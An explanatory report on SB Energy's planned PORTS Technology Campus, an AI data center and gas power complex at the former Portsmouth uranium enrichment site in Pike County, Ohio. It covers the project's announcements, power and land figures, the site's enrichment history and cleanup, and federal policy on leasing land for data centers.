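# The PORTS Technology Campus: a 10-gigawatt AI data center and gas power project at a former uranium enrichment site in Ohio

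## What was announced in March 2026 and what the numbers mean

The PORTS Technology Campus is a planned complex of AI data centers, gas-fired power plants and transmission lines near Piketon, in Pike County, southern Ohio. SB Energy, a US company controlled by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is developing it. Part of the campus would be on federal land, where the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant enriched uranium from 1954 to 2001, first for nuclear weapons and later for commercial reactors. The rest would be on private land nearby, most of it farmland. Since the summer of 2026, the companies have called the project the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus.

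An AI data center houses the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. These chips need so much electricity that the industry measures a data center's size in power rather than floor space. The usual figure for this campus is 10 gigawatts (GW), or ten billion watts.

### The gas plant of 17 February

The first federal announcement of the Ohio project, on 17 February 2026, covered only a natural gas power plant. The Trump administration presented it as one of three projects, together worth $36 billion, that Japan would finance. The others were an oil export facility in Texas and an industrial diamond plant in Georgia. They were the first investments under a $550 billion pledge that Japan had made in a trade deal (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put the Ohio plant at $33 billion and 9.2 GW and called it the largest gas-fired generating facility in history.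 According to Bloomberg's *Japan-Built Gas Plant Touted by Trump Would Be US’s Largest* (2026), the Commerce Department named SB Energy as the company in charge.

The department placed the plant in the "vicinity of Portsmouth", a city of about 18,000 people on the Ohio River. The city's mayor, Charlotte Gordon, had not known about it. Beasley (2026), in *Ohio state, local leaders have no knowledge of ‘world’s largest’ natural gas*, reported that Gordon had taken no part in the discussions and that the people she then called, who should have known about the plant, did not. A spokesman for Governor Mike DeWine said the governor's office had no information either. Gordon correctly guessed that the government meant the old enrichment site in nearby Pike County.

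### The partnership of 20 March

The data center became part of the plan a month later, on 20 March, when the Departments of Energy and Commerce announced a partnership with SoftBank and AEP Ohio, the regulated electric utility that serves much of the state. Lutnick, Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum traveled to Piketon for the announcement, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. They and the companies held a ceremonial groundbreaking at the site. WYSO's *Feds announce huge natural gas plant, data center project in southern Ohio* (2026) reported that some of the former enrichment buildings there were already rubble and others were still coming down.

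The Energy Department said it was leasing land at the former plant to an SB Energy affiliate. The Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) puts the first phase at 189 acres. The Commerce Department's part of the announcement was the Japanese funding, now $33.3 billion, for the 9.2 GW of gas generation it had announced in February.

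SB Energy took on most of the rest. It plans to build the data center and 10 GW of new generation, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). Gas plants account for 9.2 GW of that total, and the department did not specify the source of the remaining 0.8 GW. In a fact sheet issued with the announcement, the Department of Energy (2026) listed further commitments by the company:

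- to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission infrastructure, which it would build with AEP Ohio;
- to help pay for a faster cleanup of the contaminated site;
- to put $40 million into a community benefits agreement;
- to offer surplus generation and transmission capacity to the grid;
- to accept a special electricity rate under which the project pays for new plants and lines whether it uses the power or not;
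- to cut its electricity use, or supply backup power, during emergencies.

The department tied several of these to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a 2026 White House pledge under which technology companies pay for the power infrastructure their data centers need.

AEP Ohio (2026) was more cautious, describing the investments as planned, to follow "when approved", and saying it had only begun to plan the routes of the new lines. The Ohio Power Siting Board, the state body that must approve large power plants and transmission lines, would oversee the permits. AEP Ohio expected the site to begin receiving power in 2029.

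SB Energy said it would first invest $10 billion in a data center of 800 megawatts (MW), or 0.8 GW, which WYSO reported would come online in two years. That phase would bring 4,000 construction jobs and 300 to 400 permanent ones. At the ceremony, SoftBank chairman Masayoshi Son spoke of an initial investment of $500 billion, including money from outside investors, and $1.5 trillion in total, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank’s Son Unveils AI Data Center Project in Ohio* (2026). Neither figure appears in the Energy Department's or AEP Ohio's announcement.

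The Energy Department said that day that it expected more than 10,000 construction jobs over four years and more than 2,000 permanent jobs. An official at the event thought those numbers could grow to 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones.

Son and the Energy Department both expected construction to begin in 2026. In a document dated 18 November, Pike County (2026) still said construction was expected to start that year.

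### The headline figures

The March announcements did not name the customer or give an end date. On 17 August, OpenAI (2026) said it would lease the computing capacity and that the six-year buildout would end in 2032. The same day, the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026), which will supply the computing systems, put that capacity at 8 "IT-GW", a unit explained below.

The 10 GW figure covers a single campus on both federal and private land. In March the government said the whole data center would be on federal land. In late May SB Energy applied for a state permit to build a 10 GW complex on private land, and for a while the company seemed to be planning two campuses. A spokesperson told Forster (2026), in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*, that the two pieces of land would hold 10 GW in total and that the company had not decided how to divide it.

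| Figure | What it belongs to | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | The data center campus, federal and private land together | Department of Energy; Forster for the combined total |
| 10 GW | New power generation that SB Energy plans to build | Department of Energy |
| 9.2 GW | The gas-fired part of that generation | Department of Energy |
| $33.3 billion | Japanese funding for the gas-fired part | Department of Energy |
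| $4.2 billion | New transmission lines and substations | AEP Ohio |
| 800 MW in 2028 | First phase of the data center | OpenAI |
| $10 billion | SB Energy's investment in the first phase | WYSO |
| 8 IT-GW | Computing capacity for OpenAI | NVIDIA |
| 2032 | End of the buildout | OpenAI |

The $33.3 billion therefore pays for power plants, not computers, and the $4.2 billion is separate. AEP Ohio's 2029 date and OpenAI's 2028 date are compatible because OpenAI expects the first 800 MW to run largely on AEP's existing network. Later phases need new plants and lines.

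### Gigawatts, gigawatt-hours and IT-gigawatts

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a machine uses electricity or a plant produces it. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a campus that draws 10 gigawatts for one hour uses 10 gigawatt-hours. If it drew 10 gigawatts for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use 87,600 gigawatt-hours.

The gigawatt figures in the table are capacities, meaning the most that a plant can produce or a campus can draw. Actual output is lower because power plants stop for maintenance and their owners turn them down when electricity is cheap. Gas plants with 9.2 GW of capacity would produce about 80,600 gigawatt-hours a year if they always ran at full power, and about 48,400 if they averaged 60 percent of full power. Data centers also do not always run at full capacity.

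The difference between 10 GW and 8 IT-GW is one of where the measurement takes place. IT-gigawatts count only the power that reaches the computing equipment. A data center also needs electricity for cooling, and it loses some in converting high-voltage current into a form that chips can use. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

total facility power = IT power × PUE

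The ratio of total power (10 GW) to IT power (8 GW) is 1.25, which is an ordinary value for power usage effectiveness (PUE). Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). NVIDIA said that at least 10 GW of new generation "results in" 8 IT-GW. It did not break down the 2 GW difference, so some of it may be spare generating capacity rather than overhead inside the buildings.

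Some sources do not distinguish the campus's total power draw from the power available to its computers. Buckeye Country 105.5 (2026), in *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development*, gives the campus 8 GW, but quotes a fact sheet in which Pike County's commissioners wrote of 10 GW of "AI compute capacity" for the same buildings. The 800 MW figure for the first phase is not labeled "IT". If it is the draw from the grid, the same 10-to-8 ratio would leave about 640 MW for the computers.

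One gigawatt can supply roughly 750,000 homes at a given moment, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026), so 10 GW could supply about 7.5 million. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. At full size, the Ohio campus would have nearly eight times as much IT power and would be three and a half times the size of the largest planned data center on Epoch AI's list, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin. Epoch AI includes planned sites only once construction has started and completion is reasonably likely, and the Ohio campus was not among its top five.

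### How the power would reach the campus

A large electricity customer in Ohio connects to the grid through a utility, in this case AEP Ohio, which owns the wires, delivers the power and collects regulated charges for delivery. Those wires are part of a larger grid covering Ohio and other states, operated by PJM, which owns no lines or plants itself. PJM runs the wholesale market where power plants sell their output, directs the plants so that supply matches demand from minute to minute, and coordinates the planning of new lines.

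SB Energy's gas plants would feed the grid and the data center would draw from it, although officials also spoke of some on-site generation. Electricity on the grid cannot be traced from a particular plant to a particular customer. If a turbine failed, other plants in the region would make up the loss. Any surplus beyond what the campus needed would flow to other customers, which is what SB Energy means by offering excess capacity. The utility has to build for the most power a customer may draw, even if the customer rarely draws that much. The special rate in the March announcement addresses that cost.

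The first steps in this process came before the project was public. On 3 February, AEP told a PJM planning committee that a customer wanted 800 MW near Piketon by December 2027. AEP did not name the customer, but the size and location match SB Energy's first phase. On 7 April, AEP proposed a solution, described in PJM's *AEP Supplemental Projects* (2026). AEP would build a switching station called Monza, connect it to the existing Don Marquis station with two 1.8-mile lines, and run two short feeds from Monza to the customer. The estimated cost was $156.6 million, mostly for the station, and AEP saw no other workable option. Other parties then had ten days to comment. Before submitting the project for PJM's regional plan, AEP still had to check that the new equipment would not harm the rest of the grid.

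A request of this size was not unusual. At the same April meeting, AEP presented one for 787 MW in Sunbury and another for 638 MW in New Albany, both in central Ohio. The later phases at Piketon, which make up the remaining 9.2 GW, are far larger and call for 765-kilovolt lines. Each of these can carry six times as much energy as one of the proposed 345-kilovolt Monza lines, according to AEP Ohio.

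### Timeline, February to December 2026

- 3 February: AEP presents the request for 800 MW near Piketon to PJM's planning committee.
- February: An SB Energy subsidiary leases 189 acres of the federal site, according to a trade directory entry, Baxtel's *SB Energy*.
- 17 February: The Commerce Department announces a 9.2 GW gas plant near Portsmouth with Japanese funding.
- 20 March: The Departments of Energy and Commerce announce the campus, and the partners hold a groundbreaking ceremony.
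- 21 March: Twenty-one companies, SoftBank among them, declare their interest in taking part, according to SoftBank's *Launch of the “Portsmouth Consortium”* (2026).
- 7 April: AEP presents its $156.6 million plan for connecting the first 800 MW.
- 27 May: SB Energy applies to the US Army Corps of Engineers for a permit on the private land, as it states in SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*.
- 28 May: SB Energy applies to the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency for a permit to affect wetlands and streams there.
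- 16 June: The campus enters FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates permit timetables without waiving any law, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026).
- July: The Ohio agency finds a water-quality filing incomplete and asks for more information, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026).
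- 17 August: OpenAI announces its 20-year lease, and NVIDIA announces credit support and a $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy.
- October: SB Energy says it will start clearing and grading land within weeks, according to Baxtel.
- 18 November: Pike County's commissioners approve a term sheet, a non-binding summary of a future contract with SB Energy, on the day they first see it whole, as described by Salley (2026), in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*.
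- 24 November: About 100 people attend the commissioners' open house on the term sheet, according to Buckeye Country 105.5.
- Late December: Federal agencies aim to complete key parts of the environmental review and permitting, on the schedule that Data Center Frontier reported in August.

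## The site: from uranium enrichment to data center land

The "PORTS" in the campus's name is the government's abbreviation for the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear weapons program, chose the site along the Scioto River in August 1952. The country was building up its nuclear arsenal and needed more enriched uranium than its plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Paducah, Kentucky, could supply. The first equipment at Portsmouth started up in 1954 and the whole plant was running by March 1956, according to *Evaluation of Environmental Radiological Sampling Data* (2024), a study by the federal Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR).

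### How the plant enriched uranium

Natural uranium is a mixture of two main isotopes, or kinds of atom. More than 99 percent of it is uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the slightly lighter isotope that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Most commercial reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons need around 90 percent. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the plant separated them by weight:

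1. Workers heated uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine, until it became a gas.
2. A compressor pushed the gas into a vessel filled with porous tubes.
3. The lighter molecules moved slightly faster, so slightly more of them passed through the tube walls.
4. The half of the gas that had passed through went on to the next stage. The other half went back to the stage before.

Each pass achieved very little. A molecule of the gas weighs 349 atomic mass units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 if it contains uranium-238. At the same temperature, the speeds of the two differ by the square root of the ratio of their weights:

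√(352 ÷ 349) ≈ 1.0043

At best, one pass raised the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 0.43 percent. Portsmouth could produce uranium that was 97.65 percent uranium-235, which required raising that ratio about 5,800-fold. This would take about 2,000 successive passes at 0.43 percent each. The plant had 4,020 stages, according to the Portsmouth Virtual Museum's *Uranium Enrichment*, partly because real barriers were less effective than ideal ones and partly because some stages recovered uranium-235 from the leftover gas.

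The plant needed so much electricity because the gas lost pressure at every barrier, so each stage needed a compressor to restore it. Compression also heated the gas, which then had to be cooled. Half of the gas went backward at each stage, so the machines pumped the same uranium many times. The largest motors had 3,300 horsepower, or about 2.5 MW each.

Three enormous buildings held the enrichment equipment. Uranium entered at X-333, the largest, and the depleted gas left from X-330. The most highly enriched material came out of X-326, the smallest. The plant stopped making its most enriched product in the mid-1960s and turned to fuel for Navy ships and power stations. From 1991 it made only low-enriched uranium for commercial reactors, until enrichment ended in May 2001.

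### The power supply and what is left of it

Fifteen power companies in the region set up the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) to supply the plant. OVEC built two coal-fired power stations, Kyger Creek in Cheshire, Ohio, and Clifty Creek in Madison, Indiana, with a combined capacity of 2,354 MW. Under an agreement signed in 1956, they were to deliver 1,950 MW to Portsmouth continuously, or about 17,000 gigawatt-hours a year.

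Two switchyards on the site received the power and could together handle up to 2,200 MW, according to the Portsmouth Virtual Museum's *X-533 Electrical Switchyard*. The plant's peak demand was therefore around 2 GW, which was unusually large for a single customer in the 1950s but a fifth of what the new campus would draw.

Part of this system still works. Crews demolished the X-533 switchyard in 2011, three years after the Energy Department switched it off, but the other switchyard, X-530, remains in operation. Kyger Creek also still generates power, which has gone to OVEC's owners since the agreement to supply the enrichment plant ended in 2003. AEP plans to connect the first 800 MW of the data center to the Don Marquis substation, which it built in 1969 to tie OVEC's network to others.

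The site's two well fields could supply about 40 million gallons of water a day, and current use is less than 2 million. Kevin Shoemaker of the Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative (SODI), the local body that promotes reuse of the site, gave these figures at a public meeting in April 2026. The minutes are in the Portsmouth Site Specific Advisory Board's *Proposed Agenda for April 21, 2026 Board Meeting* (2026). The board is a citizens' panel that advises the Energy Department on the cleanup. Shoemaker also told its members that the natural gas line serving the site was at most eight inches wide and that any gas-fired project would need a bigger one.

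### Demolition and cleanup

The cleanup began in 1989, while the plant was still running, under a court-approved agreement between the Energy Department and Ohio's environmental regulator. Demolition of the main buildings had to wait. After 2001 the government kept the plant on standby in case it needed to restart enrichment, and gave up that option in 2005. The United States Enrichment Corporation, which had leased the plant since 1993, returned it to the department in 2011.

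Crews then spent nine years preparing X-326 for demolition. They took more than a million measurements of residual contamination and shipped over 7,000 components to licensed disposal sites elsewhere. They tore the building down between May 2021 and June 2022. According to the Department of Energy, the $160 million project finished $28.5 million under budget and 16 months early.

Workers are now demolishing X-333. The building is 1,456 feet long and 970 feet wide, with 66 acres of floor space, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Demolition begins on Portsmouth’s largest processing building* (2025). Structural demolition started on 25 September 2025. By May 2026 a modified excavator was cutting through the steel frame, and in June the Department of Energy (2026) announced that workers had removed the last of nearly 15,000 panels containing asbestos.

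The third building, X-330, is still standing, and demolition is behind schedule. When X-326 came down in 2022, ExchangeMonitor reported that the target was to demolish the other two by 2030. The department now expects X-333 alone to take until 2030 or 2031. Forster wrote that the whole cleanup would cost billions of dollars and continue into the next decade.

Most of the rubble stays in Pike County. In the northeast corner of the site, the department is building a permanent landfill of more than 100 acres, the On-Site Waste Disposal Facility, for low-level radioactive debris and soil. The landfill has liners underneath and will have a grass-covered cap. It is designed to hold more than five million cubic yards of waste in ten cells. By December 2025, contractors had finished four cells and placed more than 651,000 cubic yards of waste in them, about two-thirds of their capacity, according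 to the Department of Energy's *By the Numbers* (2025). Debris too contaminated for the landfill goes to other states. The shipments from X-326 contained more than 99 percent of the radioactivity that crews detected in the building's debris.

The landfill has also helped clear land for redevelopment. Shoemaker said the department and the community had agreed to use contaminated soil from the old industrial area as fill, instead of bringing in clean soil and leaving scattered patches of the site unusable.

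Cleaning up the groundwater will take longer. It has four plumes of trichloroethylene, a solvent workers used to degrease the enrichment equipment. Contractors use underground walls to keep the plumes from spreading and pump the water out for treatment. So far they have treated more than a billion gallons and removed about 38,000 pounds of the solvent.

### Radioactive material outside the fence

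In September 2017 an air monitor across from Zahn's Corner Middle School, about a mile and a half from the site boundary, detected neptunium-237, a radioactive element that is almost always a by-product of nuclear reactors. Portsmouth had no reactor, but between 1973 and 1976 it received about four metric tons of recycled uranium from a government reprocessing plant. The department estimated that this uranium contained less than a gram of neptunium and less than a milligram of plutonium.

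The public learned of the detection in March 2019, when the department released its environmental report for 2017. By then residents had collected dust from the school and attics, along with soil and creek sediment. Michael Ketterer, a chemist at Northern Arizona University, analyzed the samples. In April he reported enriched uranium inside the school and in some homes. He also reported neptunium and plutonium whose atomic ratios did not match the fallout from old weapons tests. The school district closed Zahn's Corner in May.

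Officials argued that the traces were no threat to public health. David Manuta, formerly the plant's lead scientist, disagreed and told a radio program that any amount of neptunium was alarming (Ideastream Public Media, 2019). The Energy Department's own team found no neptunium or plutonium above detection limits in the school's air, and the radioactivity it could wipe off surfaces there was less than 0.1 percent of the allowable level. The department also backed independent sampling of the area and asked ATSDR to evaluate all the data.

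These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ketterer counted atoms to find out where the material had come from, using a method that can identify quantities far too small for an ordinary radiation survey to detect. The department and ATSDR assessed how large a dose people might receive. In 2019, ATSDR calculated that breathing neptunium at the level detected near the school would give a person a radiation dose of 0.3 millirem a year, compared with the 310 millirem the average American receives each year from natural sources.

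In its full study, released in March 2024, ATSDR concluded that radioactive material within six miles of the site was "not expected to harm people's health". Some samples contained neptunium or plutonium above background levels, but ATSDR estimated the resulting doses at less than one thirty-thousandth of those known to have caused disease in people.

That is strong evidence, but only about recent exposure to radioactive material. The study used samples from 2016 to 2022, so it could not measure what residents breathed while the plant was enriching uranium. It did not cover chemicals or workers' exposure. ATSDR did not try to determine where the material came from, and it could not use Ketterer's air results because they gave radioactivity per gram of filter rather than per volume of air. The agency's 1996 assessment of the plant found no apparent hazard to the public but did not consider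 neptunium or plutonium.

### The county's cancer rate

Many residents' concerns begin with the illness around them. At the April 2026 meeting, speakers presented a statement by Lee Blackburn, a former member of the advisory board. It cited studies by the Radiation and Public Health Project, a research group critical of nuclear power. According to the statement, the group found that cancer death rates in the Piketon area were 50 percent above the national average and the highest of Ohio's 88 counties, and that deaths from all causes were 85 percent above the national rate.

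These figures, if right, show that Pike County has a serious health problem, but not what causes it. Smoking, poverty and poor access to medical care also raise cancer deaths, and county statistics do not separate people who lived near the plant or worked in it from everyone else. The even larger excess in deaths from all causes suggests that much of the problem has little to do with radiation.

A stronger study would follow individuals and compare their illnesses with where they had lived, worked and gone to school. Gina Doyle, of the local group Don't Dump On Us, asked the board for such a study and said that families had spent years compiling the names, dates and exposures. ATSDR had decided in 2019 that an epidemiological study was not warranted because the doses were too low to produce a visible effect. Its reasoning is sound for the doses it calculated, but it based them on recent samples,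 and cancer can appear decades after an exposure. Even a well-designed study might not settle the question, because only about 12,700 people lived within six miles of the site in 2010, and a moderate increase in one type of cancer is hard to tell from chance in a population that small.

The department's current answer relies on monitoring. Its contractor told the board that the highest dose a member of the public could have received from the site in 2024 was 0.088 millirem, while the annual limit is 100 millirem. Manuta, who attended, objected that such figures are calculated by subtracting background radiation from a reading, and that a very small remainder is very uncertain. The objection is fair, but a dose a hundred times higher would still be below the limit.

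The school never reopened. Congress has approved money for a new one, Salley reported in the *Scioto Valley Guardian*. The district has tried to auction the old building "as is", according to *Ohio Radiation Contamination*, an episode of the antinuclear podcast Nuclear Hotseat.

### Earlier plans for the land

The data center is the latest of several plans for the site. The first was to continue enriching uranium, but with centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning the gas at high speed and need far less electricity than gaseous diffusion. The United States Enrichment Corporation planned a large commercial centrifuge plant at Piketon in the 2000s but did not complete it. Its successor, Centrus Energy, has run a small group of centrifuges there since 2023, enriching uranium at a tiny fraction of the site's former scale. Several small reactor designs require the fuel they make, which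 is more enriched than ordinary reactor fuel.

A second approach was to give land to the community. About 15 years ago, Ohio University asked local people what they wanted the site to become, and most favored industry. The Energy Department then began transferring parcels to SODI: 80 acres in 2018, 226 acres in 2023 and a third parcel in 2025, more than 350 acres in total. SODI envisioned an "integrated energy system" in which new power plants would supply industry on the site.

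Nuclear companies were the most prominent candidates. Shoemaker's map for the board showed an area for power generation that reflected discussions with Oklo, which is developing small reactors, and Trillium, which plans to make hydrogen. Shoemaker understood that 12 to 16 reactors of about 75 MW each were under consideration, for a total of 900 to 1,200 MW. These projects were still plans in April 2026. The reactors would produce about a tenth of the power that SB Energy wants. The board wrote that no local body could have anticipated "the sheer magnitude" of the new proposal.

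### The federal land

Portsmouth is one of 16 federal sites that the Energy Department has considered for data centers. In November 2025, three months before the first public announcement of the Ohio project, the department proposed to lease out 189 acres there, which it called "Batch 1". It cited a law that lets it lease land at former nuclear weapons facilities for economic development and the section of the federal cleanup law that covers contaminated government property (Department of Energy's *CX-270875* (2025)).

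The lease was in place by the end of April 2026. The tenant is Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC, and the Department of Energy's *CX-270956* (2026) gives AI and cloud data centers as the purpose. That notice concerned an environmental site assessment of the 189 acres, a type of survey developers use to find existing contamination. The "CX" in both titles stands for categorical exclusion, meaning the department considered the action too minor to need a detailed environmental review. The exclusions apply to the lease and the survey, and federal agencies are reviewing construction on the private land separately.

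Because the land is leased, the government still owns it, and SB Energy would pay no property tax on it. In an earlier panel discussion about reactors and data centers on federal sites, Piketon village council member Jennifer Chandler said she would prefer the department to transfer the land to private owners so that it became taxable (ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Energy Security Monitor Vol. 1 No. 4*).

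### The private land

SB Energy told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it expected to put a substantial majority of its 17 data center buildings on private land outside the federal boundary, according to *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026). State records from September and October place six of the buildings near Bobo Road.

SB Energy has given two figures for the size of this land. In its May application to the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency, it gave about 1,016 acres north and east of the old plant. Forster found that three companies, Woodburn Heights, Green Eyes and Roe Farms, owned most of those acres and that SB Energy had options to buy. In its notice to the federal permitting program, SB Energy gave about 2,700 acres. It described the project in nearly the same words both times, as data centers and gas plants with their roads, substations and power lines, so leaving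 out the power plants alone does not explain the smaller figure. That figure may cover only the parcels that needed the state permit.

The land's ownership is also unclear. In the federal notice, SB Energy referred to "SB Energy-owned private lands", but in the state application it claimed only options, which give a buyer the right to purchase on agreed terms without any obligation to do so. SB Energy may have bought some parcels and held options on others.

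| Acres | What the figure covers | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,777 | The original federal site | Federal, apart from land since transferred | Department of Energy |
| About 1,200 | The old industrial area inside the site's Perimeter Road | Demolition and cleanup under way | ATSDR |
| More than 350 | Three parcels of the federal site | Transferred to SODI | Department of Energy |
| 189 | "Batch 1" of the federal site | Leased for data centers | Department of Energy |
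| About 1,016 | Private land in the state permit application | Purchase options | Forster |
| About 2,700 | Private land in the federal permitting notice | Described as owned by SB Energy | SB Energy |
| 3,700 | The whole campus | Unexplained | Baxtel |

The last figure is the least reliable. Baxtel, a trade directory, does not explain it, and it is well above the combined total of the lease and the larger private figure, which is roughly 2,900 acres. It is close to the size of the entire federal site, most of which SB Energy has not leased.

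By the company's figures, the leased federal land is 7 to 16 percent of the total. That share could grow. The name "Batch 1" implies that other batches may follow, and Jud Lilly, the department's acting site lead, told the advisory board that the company was interested in "coming in behind us" as crews finished cleaning up more areas. In June, though, Forster could not determine how much of the federal site was ready for building.

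### What SB Energy is to pay toward the cleanup

SB Energy has a reason to help pay for the cleanup because it could use more of the federal site sooner if the work went faster. The Department of Energy did not give an amount when it announced the company's commitment in March, so it is impossible to say whether the money would bring the end date forward by months or years.

Greg Simonton, the department's coordinator for the advisory board, said that more funding had generally meant faster cleanup and earlier redevelopment. He added that the department might change the order of the work to suit a new use but would still have to do all of it. The board supported the faster pace and asked for more environmental monitoring, because construction crews would work next to the demolition of buildings that once held enriched uranium.

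## The Energy Department's program to put data centers on its land

The 189-acre lease at Portsmouth is part of a federal effort to put AI data centers on government land. The policy dates from the last week of the Biden administration. The Trump administration kept the idea, dropped most of the conditions, and found a tenant for Portsmouth before finding one for any of the four sites it had officially chosen.

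### The executive orders of 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It required the Departments of Defense and Energy each to look for at least three sites that private companies could lease for "frontier" data centers, meaning those able to develop AI models near the state of the art. The departments were to hold open, competitive calls for proposals and announce the winners by the end of June. The target was full operation by the end of 2027.

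A winning company would have had to pay fair market value for the land, along with every related cost, from the government's environmental reviews to the eventual removal of the buildings. It would also have had to secure enough new clean power to match its electricity use hour by hour. Gas plants counted as clean only if they captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. The Energy Department's March 2026 announcements about Portsmouth do not mention carbon capture.

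Operators would also have had to work with the federal AI Safety Institute to evaluate their models for national security risks. They would have had to follow security standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The Energy Department began its own search under Trump. On 3 April 2025 it named 16 possible sites and issued a request for information, which asks companies and the public for ideas without committing the government to anything. According to the department's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025), the sites already had energy infrastructure and could get fast permits for new power generation "such as nuclear". The department kept the end of 2027 as its target for starting operations. The list included Portsmouth and its sister enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, as well as the Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge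 Reservation in Tennessee and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July and replaced it with the White House's *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order applies to data centers that need more than 100 MW and extends federal support to the gas, coal, nuclear or geothermal equipment that powers them. It drops Biden's requirements for clean power, fair market value and model evaluations.

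The new order also changed how companies would get land. It requires the Defense Department to lease competitively but sets no such rule for the Energy Department, which must instead consult the Commerce Department about which companies should receive its land. This matters for Portsmouth because Commerce was also in charge of the Japanese investment money.

On 24 July the Energy Department picked Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River as the first sites where it would invite private developers. Its *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* described the four as well suited to large data centers and new power plants, and said the department was still evaluating other sites. That description would have fit Portsmouth about as well as Paducah.

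### What a developer gets, and what it gives

The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), for example, offered about 245 acres in two areas at Oak Ridge. One is next to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which runs one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The other includes the site of K-25, a demolished uranium enrichment plant that used the same process as Portsmouth.

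The developer gets less than the department's publicity might suggest. The lease covers only the land, "as-is", and the developer has to negotiate separately for any power, water or other government services. Strong transmission lines run nearby, but the developer has to arrange its own connection with the utility. The area beside the laboratory is outside the security fence, so the developer would have to protect its own buildings. The location does offer nuclear and computing expertise, through a large local workforce of engineers and technicians and the chance to work with the laboratory.

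In return, the developer has to finance, build and operate the project, and eventually take it down and restore the land. It also has to bring new power generation or a plan to work with someone who is building it in the region. For the laboratory's part of the land, the department also wanted proposals that might meet some of its own computing needs from October 2028. It listed five factors for judging offers: the project description, the project plan, the company's experience, its finances and "Return to the Government".

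The terms at Idaho were similar. The department expected projects there to work without direct government funding, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

Under the Oak Ridge document, a project could extend beyond the federal property, and a developer could start with a data center on grid power and add its own generation later. SB Energy plans to do both at Portsmouth.

### The power to lease, and the environmental review

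The department does not rely on one law for all its land. At Oak Ridge it used the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which gives it general authority to lease property to outsiders. At Portsmouth it cited three other provisions in the Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2025), dated 17 November:

- **The Hall Amendment** lets the department lease land it does not currently need at sites it is closing or converting. The first term can last up to ten years, with an option to renew for longer, and the rent can be below market value.
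- **Part 770 of its regulations** covers the sale or lease of land at defense nuclear facilities for economic development.
- **Section 120(h) of the Superfund law**, the main federal law on contaminated sites, sets the conditions for handing over contaminated government property.

The Superfund law gives the department a reason to lease the land rather than sell it. A deed for contaminated federal land normally has to include a promise that the government has finished the necessary cleanup, but a lease does not. A tenant can therefore move in much sooner than a buyer could at a site where demolition will continue into the 2030s.

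The department also has to comply with the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of their major decisions. It used a categorical exclusion for "property transfers" to cover the Portsmouth lease, and another for "site characterization and environmental monitoring" to cover the tenant's survey of the land. Each time, an official certified that the action fitted the category, that there were no extraordinary circumstances and that the department had not "segmented" the proposal, meaning split a larger project into pieces small enough to escape review.

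The last of these is the easiest to dispute. The Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026), dated 29 April, mentions data centers and names a tenant, while the November form did neither. A critic could fairly call the lease the first piece of a very large project. The department could reply that the lease's first phase is for studies. In that phase, the tenant is to find out whether a campus there is feasible and what permits, design and construction it would require. That work was still to be done in April 2026, a month after the groundbreaking ceremony.

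SB Energy also had not asked the department for permits to build. In its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, the company requested federal help with permits for the private land and said it was not seeking any Energy Department permitting support "at this time".

Trump's July order directs agencies to identify existing exclusions that could speed up data centers and to create more. It also presumes that federal financial aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not give the government enough control to require a review.

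### How Portsmouth came first

In the fall of 2025 the department opened competitions for its four chosen sites, which did not include Portsmouth. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the competitions opened on 9 September for Idaho, 30 September for Oak Ridge and Savannah River, and 31 October for Paducah.

Three of the four competitions were still open on 17 November, when the department proposed to lease out the 189 acres at Portsmouth. In a slide presentation for the department on 4 December, *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced Reactors*, Akers (2025) stated that the department was "committed to a competitive process for all sites". The slide was about the four chosen sites, so "all sites" may not include Portsmouth. By February, an SB Energy subsidiary reportedly had the lease.

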